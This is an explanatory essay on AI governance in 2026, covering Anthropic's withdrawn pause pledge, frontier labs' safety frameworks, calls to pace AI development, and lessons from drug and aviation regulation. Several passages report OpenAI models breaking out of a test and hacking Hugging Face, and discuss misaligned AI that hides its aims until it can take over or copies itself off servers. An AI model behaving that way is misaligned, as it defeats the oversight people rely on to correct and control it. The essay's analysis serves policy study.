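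Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

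The same introduction acknowledges that this situation had "not yet arisen". No careless rival had forced Anthropic to choose between pausing and falling behind. The company gave up the promise because it expected to face that choice later.

Some of Anthropic's other reasons had little to do with rivals. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but federal policy had turned toward competitiveness and growth. And one company might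 be unable to put some of the safeguards in place alone. A RAND report described the report's highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that a company has an incentive to decide that its model has not crossed a threshold if crossing it means expensive safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged that its own model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do an entry-level researcher's work. The opposite judgment would have created an extra obligation for the company. Anthropic added that this ability was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

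Competitive pressure fits the rewrite better than any other explanation, though the unclear evidence would also have been a problem for a company with no rivals. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason counted. A company that just wanted to drop a burdensome promise could have given the same reasons.

### How outsiders judged the rewrite

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They do think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would also have credibly signaled that the company thought the danger was serious. Anthropic would not achieve the same effect by publishing a report in which it says the risk is too high and then justifies going ahead.

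They were less troubled than others because they had never thought a pause likely. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the danger. They preferred an open withdrawal to either. They also valued the new reports, particularly because the reports cover models that a company uses internally before releasing them.

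The critics also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and that the policy requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances. They worried that other companies would cite the change to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They argued that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

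In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the government should have the power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Other critics concluded that Anthropic's promises could not be trusted. They had a point, because a promise to act against one's own interest is useful only if it holds when that interest is strong, and Anthropic withdrew this one before keeping it had ever required a major sacrifice.

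### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix to the policy lists how Anthropic will respond to competitors. The list uses the term "highly capable", which covers models that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or AI that doubles the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
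| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix does not promise a delay when a competitor is close behind and careless. The race reply is about this situation, which may be common if, as Amodei says, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in that case. In version 3.1, released in April 2026, it added language on pausing outside the listed situations because readers had asked for clarification.

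Conditional promises can still do some good. In the earlier payoff example, two companies that each want to do what the other does can both be careful if they trust each other. But the result depends on where they start, so two companies with strong safeguards can keep them if each weakens its own only after seeing the other do so, while two with weaker safeguards can stay at that level if each waits for evidence that the other has improved. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's rewrite as a move from the stronger starting point to the weaker one.

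OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own clauses about rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version published in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce the change publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival. The clause in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, is broader and has fewer conditions. Google DeepMind recommends its safeguards to the whole industry and says that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones.

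OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these in one respect, because it stops the company from lowering its safeguards all the way to its rival's level. It would still permit a slow decline, since if one company relaxes its safeguards and OpenAI follows but stays slightly safer, a third company can cite both to justify relaxing its own. All of these clauses are consistent with competitive pressure, and they also show that the companies took it seriously enough to plan for it in writing.

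OpenAI still promises to stop development if a model reaches the risk level it calls "critical", until it can build better controls. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought OpenAI's models may have reached that level in July 2026, when the models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of that month, so the company itself again had to decide whether its promise applied.

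### Anthropic reaches a threshold

The latest version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It revises the definition of the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic admits has "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the new definition, progress must be twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best sustained period before such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year makes models 9 times better by some measure of computing power and efficiency, a doubled year makes them about 81 times better (9 × 9).

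In its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than double. METR, which had access to an unredacted version, calculated from the company's figures that it was a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward the view that they hadn't.

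On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what current models had done. Under the earlier policy, it would have had to pause unless it had the matching safeguards in place or used the exception. Now it had to carry out its own plans, which include keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats from staff or AI systems. The company also has to research better security, test its models' alignment systematically and submit its risk reports to outside review.

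These are real obligations, and Anthropic met one early. It had given itself until January 2027 to build an internal method that could find ways around its biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on October 6. But the company can meet all of these obligations without slowing down.

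The risk reports are a better argument for the new policy. Anthropic argues in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in its models. It also lists ways it could be wrong, which few businesses do for their main product. For example, the models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Competition limits what the public can learn from this, however. Anthropic redacted some of METR's findings, including forecasts for future models, because publishing them might speed up other developers. Its November 10 decision depended on such forecasts, so outsiders can't fully check it. The reports fit both explanations, since openness about risk may win customers and staff, while rivalry determines how much the company leaves out.

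### Asking for the means to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause work on the most capable models. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, in a passage quoted in BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026). OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments should set the rules, not private companies acting alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

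On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of the competing companies published a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that the world lacks these tools. One of their main worries was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control.

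The statement did not call for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the many signers he had spoken to did not want one. He said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support and verify the slowdown.

Amodei signed, as did several of Anthropic's co-founders. Other signers included OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly backed the request, but Google's and Meta's support is less clear because a senior scientist's signature does not commit the employer.

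One objection is that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. Amodei signed, and unlike a junior researcher, he can change his company's pace. The signers answered that no company can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". A company that stops can't easily tell whether its rivals have stopped too, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that restraint often depends on being able to tell, so the signers were asking for something that one company can't supply.

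That answer justifies a long pause well but is weak when applied to a short delay. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face incident, and within four months Anthropic had delayed a model. The companies could also have done more on their own to make their work visible to each other. *Pacing the Frontier* is consistent with competitive pressure, and it required very little of the signers' employers. Still, rivals don't usually ask a government for the means to restrain them all, and a company that thought the danger was imaginary would have no reason to let its chief scientist sign such a request.

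### The campaign against Anthropic

In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, criticized Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). In a November 18 statement, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, prominent critics called the company "not a safe AI company". They objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while trying to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist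 Steven Pinker. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

The closest thing to a reply came twelve days later, when Amodei (2026) defended the company's strategy in general terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a careful company makes its rivals more careful. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

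This adds to the incentive argument, because skilled researchers may notice safety practices that customers can't see. But Amodei gives no figures, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. His larger objection is that the company also leads a race to superintelligence, which pushes its competitors to move faster. He believes the industry's best safety practices are still far from good enough, and if he is right, they don't make up for speeding up the race.

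Amodei writes that the strategy works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He and his critics therefore agree that Anthropic contributes to the race, but they disagree about whether its influence on other companies justifies doing so. Nobody has a good way to measure that influence.

### What slowing down alone looks like

Amodei was among the company leaders who called for a slower pace in September 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had responded by moving pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company would use the time to protect the weights better and improve alignment. No security incident or credible fear of one had caused the delay (Lotz,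 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic made other changes that slowed it down. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for catching misuse improved, which delayed some launches. OpenAI made a smaller sacrifice after the Hugging Face incident by encrypting the unreleased model involved and cutting off its researchers' access. These restrictions were voluntary, unlike the suspension of two Anthropic models after a Commerce Department order in June.

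The six-week delay is the best evidence in 2026 that a company will give up some speed without a law or scandal forcing it to. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. It is hard to say how far the delay set the company back, because chips that aren't training one model can do other work.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement to close at $106.45, after dipping below their offering price of $83 the week before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may value caution, as the incentive argument would predict, or they may have agreed with the critics that six weeks was too short to matter. One day's price movement can't show which explanation is right, and other news may have contributed.

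Under another of its new rules, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at improving later models. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, citing Reuters, that Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. That is about four to six times as long as he is willing to wait without requiring the same of rivals, which gives a rough measure of competitive pressure.

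The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Dario Amodei and his rule are both far too timid. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei's offer, he writes, amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver ought to stop. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that there will be six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks.

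Amodei rejects stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. People who agree that companies can build it safely may see a six-week delay and a two-week wait as sensible first steps, but people who think the next few generations of AI could escape control will think these measures do little. Both measures are consistent with companies being cautious only as far as competitive pressure allows.

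### A limit for everyone

Amodei also proposed that the law bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security improve to match. This closely resembles the if-then promise Anthropic made in 2023 and withdrew in 2026, except that it would bind every company. The proposal is consistent with the company's explanation for the withdrawal, but the kind of limit Anthropic once promised to follow voluntarily now depends on Congress.

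On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

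An agreed limit needs a measure, and they suggested one from Pachocki called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and one that gave each a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5. Lower is better, so a limit would be a floor that no model could go below until its developer had proved the safeguards.

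Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. For instance, a developer could reward a model for successful hacking and make it much better at hacking while barely changing its ability to predict ordinary text.

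If Kaplan is right, companies could obey such a limit while their models became more dangerous. His criticism would be just as valid if his company had no competitors, though each company also has reason to prefer a measure that favors its own models. The exchange fits both explanations. The leaders of two fierce rivals say they want a limit, and each has proposed one that would apply to both companies.

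## Can rules made after harm arrive in time?

A limit that binds every AI company requires a law, and governments have often passed safety laws only after people died. The political version of the objection is that early, limited AI accidents will likewise lead to rules that prevent a catastrophe. Five things have to happen for that to work.

1. An AI system does visible harm.
2. Investigators find the cause.
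3. The public cares enough to put pressure on politicians.
4. Legislators pass a law that addresses the cause.
5. An agency enforces the law.

Any of these steps can fail. The harm may build up too gradually to provoke a reaction, or be too large to recover from. Investigators may blame the wrong cause, especially if the company holds the evidence. Voters may be used to such accidents or preoccupied with something else, such as a war. An industry may persuade legislators not to act, and an agency may lack the staff or expertise to enforce the laws they do pass. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a report from a British foreign affairs institute, contrasts the €1 billion that the European Union allocated to enforce and implement its AI Act with the $527 billion that analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest in 2026.

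### Two drug disasters

American drug law is one of the best examples of rules made after harm working. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, because the law didn't require it.

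The company first shipped "Elixir Sulfanilamide" in early September. On October 11 doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search, and they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The rest killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the drug only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not, and the company would have broken no law if it had called the drug a "solution".

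A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II*, a page of the agency's official history. On November 16 the Senate demanded a full account of the deaths, which the FDA puts at 107. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the new law on June 25, 1938, about eight and a half months after the doctors' report. It required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

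That law helped protect Americans from a worse disaster. Thalidomide was a popular sedative that doctors in many countries recommended for morning sickness, and it caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. The German pediatrician Widukind Lenz warned its maker of the danger on November 15, 1961, as Tantibanchachai recounts in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In the United States, the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had held up approval because the company seeking it had not shown that the drug was safe in pregnancy. But the company had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for loosely supervised trials. About 20,000 Americans took them, and 17 women among them later reported having deformed babies.

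Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices and misleading advertising, and his bill was losing momentum. In July 1962 he told the press about thalidomide. The FDA drafted new safety provisions for the bill, both houses passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Until then, a company could sell a new drug if the agency failed to object in time. The new law required companies to get the agency's approval, prove that the drug worked, and report any serious side effects.

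In both cases, Congress could act within a year because the disaster rescued a bill that was already mostly drafted, and an agency was ready to enforce it. Chatham House draws a similar lesson from the 2008 financial crisis, after which governments tightened banking rules through existing regulators. It contrasts this with WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganized its own response to cyberattacks, but little international regulation followed because no international body had jurisdiction.

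### Learning from plane crashes

Aviation law took longer to change. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots had to see and avoid each other. In the spring of 1958, two collisions between airliners and military jets killed another 61 people. President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act, which gave one agency control of the airspace, on August 23, 1958, almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision.

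Sometimes the cause of a disaster was hard to find. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first model of jet airliner, broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, made dozens of changes to deal with fire and other likely causes, and resumed flights on March 23. On April 8 another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. Engineers then put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered its pressure to simulate repeated flights, until metal fatigue tore it open.

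Flying became very safe because people could investigate crashes and change the rules many times. A crash killed at most a few hundred people, the wreckage usually held clues, planes of the same model shared the same faults, and everyone else was still alive to fix them. The drug disasters also had these features, though thalidomide was harder to trace because the damage appeared months after the mothers took it. When Lenz first surveyed the parents of deformed babies, about 20 percent of the mothers reported taking the drug, but half did when he asked about it by name.

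A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice fits this pattern fairly well. It harms a limited number of people, it leaves a record of what it told them, and investigators can reproduce its mistakes. Regulation after the fact is a reasonable plan for faults like this. An AI system that could seize control fits the pattern badly, because people might not survive its first serious failure.

### Too early or too late

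In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma about when to regulate a technology. While it is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs this with the "pacing problem", which is that legal institutions can't keep up with technological change.

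The EU's AI Act suffered from both problems. The European Commission's April 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Legislators added some before finishing the law in 2024, but by then European countries had AI companies of their own to protect. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the new rules, citing competitiveness, according to Chatham House.

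Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that he favored rules that adapt to new evidence. The 1938 drug law suggests another way out. Congress made companies show that each new drug was safe, so it didn't need to predict which chemical would be the next poison. This works only if somebody knows how to test for safety. A few simple animal experiments would have shown that the elixir was poisonous, but nobody has an equally reliable test for a model that may be deceiving its testers.

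The faster a technology improves, the more a delay matters. Suppose an AI agent that can finish one-hour tasks causes an accident, and the resulting law takes 24 months. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every 4 months, it doubles six times before the law takes effect. The growth is

2^(delay ÷ doubling time) = 2^(24 ÷ 4) = 64,

so legislators who were thinking about one-hour agents end up governing 64-hour agents. The same formula shows what the delays in the drug and aviation cases would mean for such a technology.

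| Law | First alarm | President's signature | Delay in months | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 drug law | October 11, 1937 | June 25, 1938 | 8.4 | 4.3 times |
| 1962 drug law | November 15, 1961 | October 10, 1962 | 10.8 | 6.5 times |
| 1958 aviation law | June 30, 1956 | August 23, 1958 | 25.8 | 87 times |

An agent that can do tasks 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous, and the figure of 64 depends heavily on the doubling time. Over a 24-month delay, capability grows 4-fold if it doubles every year, but 4,096-fold if it doubles every two months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers what would happen if AI sped up its own development this much. It warns that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, and would come too late if work on them began only after the dangerous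 capabilities arrived.

Legislators can reduce the problem by writing rules that adjust as AI systems become more capable. A ban on letting agents work unsupervised for more than an hour might be absurd two years later, but it would still make sense to require developers to show that their agents can't disable their monitoring, however capable they are. But the regulator then has to judge evidence about systems far more capable than those it knows.

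### Should society wait until it knows more?

Economists have modeled whether to hold a technology back while people learn about its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine a technology that grows faster than the one it replaces but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some industries that have adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, and λ is the rate at which it would strike if so, then

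dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ).

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous and, if it is, a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Half of the industries that adopt the technology can't stop using it, and the damage in each industry is one to five times its output. The best plan is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and take about 40 years to reach the rest. If the technology improves faster, the best plan takes almost 60 years, because the potential damage grows along with the technology's power. Private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxing its use or keeping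 it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the case for faster adoption. In his model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and they discover it sooner if more of them use it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and has a 35 percent chance of being harmful. Adopting it for one period is worth 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4. But if full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful and society can then stop, there is a 65 percent chance of gaining the second period's benefit too. At a discount factor of 0.9, that adds 0.585 and makes adoption worth 0.185. If society can't stop, the expected loss continues into the second period and the total is −0.76.

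The two models differ in how they assume people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn as time passes, which Gans calls "lab learning", while Gans assumes that they learn by using the technology. He also finds that when adoption can't be reversed, an optimist should slow down, though a mild pessimist might still adopt some AI to learn.

Both assumptions are realistic for some harms. Schools could hardly have learned in a laboratory how chatbots would affect homework, and Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks. His argument is much weaker for extinction, because there would be no second period to use what was learned. If Cotra is right that a misaligned model could behave well until it was able to take over, wider use would also increase the danger without revealing it. Acemoglu and Lensman's model is weak because it assumes that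 knowledge arrives without anyone working for it. In practice, waiting is useful only if researchers spend the time finding out whether the technology is safe.

In another paper, Gans finds that tools applied after harm occurs, particularly liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. An AI catastrophe is unlikely to be one of those scenarios because of the limits of liability.

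### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Even if society could wait safely, it would need to know when to act. Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign will ever be clear enough. He describes a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke poured into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent responded, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough.

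Yudkowsky thinks the students were less afraid of fire than of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expects plenty of warning signs from AI but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because experts will always be able to dispute what a new achievement means.

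He gives reasons to distrust experts who say a breakthrough is far off. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and the two of them flew two years later. In a survey, 352 AI researchers predicted full automation of work in 44 years when the question was worded one way and in 121 years when it was worded another.

Events since ChatGPT's release support part of Yudkowsky's claim. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people had proposed as signs that AGI was close, including winning at chess and Go, passing the Turing test and creating art. AI systems have now done all of these things and reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but this did not produce wide agreement that AGI was about to arrive.

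Yudkowsky was less accurate about how embarrassing it would remain to worry about AI. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep publicly ridiculing fears of extinction until the end. Some did, but in 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Worrying about AI became respectable without an alarm. This doesn't refute him entirely, since he allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before AGI arrived.

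Yudkowsky's essay also proposes a "law of continued failure", under which an institution that fails badly today won't suddenly act well after the next shock. He makes an exception for systems that already do most things right. That exception seems to cover the 1938 drug law, which would otherwise be a counterexample, because Congress neglected the bill for five years and then passed it within nine months of the first reported deaths. Governments that regulate AI start with much less than the FDA had, since it already had inspectors, a draft law and a simple way to test for poison, and needed little more than the votes.

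Politicians may also act before any disaster. They could wait for public anger before regulating drugs and planes because the danger fell mostly on other people. An uncontrolled AI would threaten their own lives and power, so once they understood this, they might treat it as seriously as a hostile country. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one. On this view, the main obstacle is that most people aren't paying attention, and job losses, public statements by scientists or a minor but alarming incident could change that.

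The nuclear example is only partly reassuring. The first governments to understand the weapon hurried to build it. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed nuclear disarmament but couldn't agree on terms. They signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war. So understanding the danger made governments act, but it took a near miss to make them accept a limit. The example is still hopeful because the near miss killed very few people.

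### When a warning comes but doesn't help

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real and could prompt action. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay from 2026, lists eight conditions for one to succeed. The event must be likely, early enough, vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and want to restrain AI as a result, and somebody must have a suitable policy ready. The essay concludes that it is quite plausible that no event will produce an adequate response.

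The political version of the objection fails if society does not survive the first serious accident. Suppose survivable accidents are nine times as common as catastrophic ones. If both happen at random, there is a 90 percent chance that a survivable one comes first. But a misaligned AI that was waiting for its chance would not fail at random, because it would avoid the small failures that could expose it. Less capable systems might still reveal their misalignment, as Shah expects, but somebody would then have to work out what caused it. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody can do a detailed failure analysis of an AI's mind, because companies grow AIs rather than craft them. If so, people investigating an AI accident would have no equivalent of the water-tank test that showed why Comet airliners had broken up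 in flight.

A harm that society survives may still not lead to new rules if people explain it away. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note that demands for better evidence helped to delay regulation and protect industry in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They support basing policy on evidence and argue that the first AI rules should help governments collect it, which would also make the next warning harder to dismiss.

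Some warnings would be easy to dismiss because the role of AI would be unclear. If somebody used AI to design a virus, investigators might never prove it, just as scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* adds that AI would probably help fight the outbreak, so the public might want more AI as a result.

Cyberattacks are easier to link to AI, but how much attention they get depends on who notices the damage. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security field remember the attack. A 2021 attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline was technically simpler and never reached the pipeline's controls, but it led to panic buying, lines at gas stations, and White House involvement. A model's attempt to copy itself out of a company's servers could be a far more important warning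 than either attack, but it might not disrupt anyone's daily life.

People can also take a warning seriously and respond to the wrong problem. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress passed a major education law within a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959, according to *Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. That response was quick and effective if the aim was to win a race. If a rival country used AI in a damaging attack, Congress might likewise pay for faster AI development.

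Even the successful 1962 drug law was aimed partly at a problem other than the one that prompted it. Its new requirement to prove that drugs work would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because thalidomide worked as a sedative. Tantibanchachai reports that approvals of new drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the law to 15.7 in the decade after it, and critics blamed the law for higher prices and fewer treatments. These figures show that a rule written after a disaster can change an industry in ways that go well beyond fixing the original fault, but not how much the law harmed patients, since some of the lost drugs were presumably useless.

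A warning could speed up the race between AI companies. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, players race however large the catastrophe would be, so learning that it would be worse than expected doesn't slow them down. A company that believes its AI is safer than its rivals' has even more reason to finish first. The model implies that a warning will slow the race only if it is severe enough to get governments to change the payoffs, for example by making companies liable for the damage.

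## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government had two chances to change those payoffs. In June, officials learned of a way around the safeguards on a new Anthropic model, and the government had the model offline within hours. In July, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In the months after the break-in, Congress debated bills and companies made voluntary commitments.

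### A model offline in seven hours

President Trump's technology advisers took office wanting less AI regulation. Their approach changed after April 2026, according to *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). That month Anthropic showed selected partners Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The order specifies that it does not create a mandatory licensing system.

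Anthropic released its next models a week later, on June 9. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive work, and Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards, went on general sale. On June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop any foreign national from using either model. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

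The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown shortly after midnight. It took about seven hours to withdraw a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

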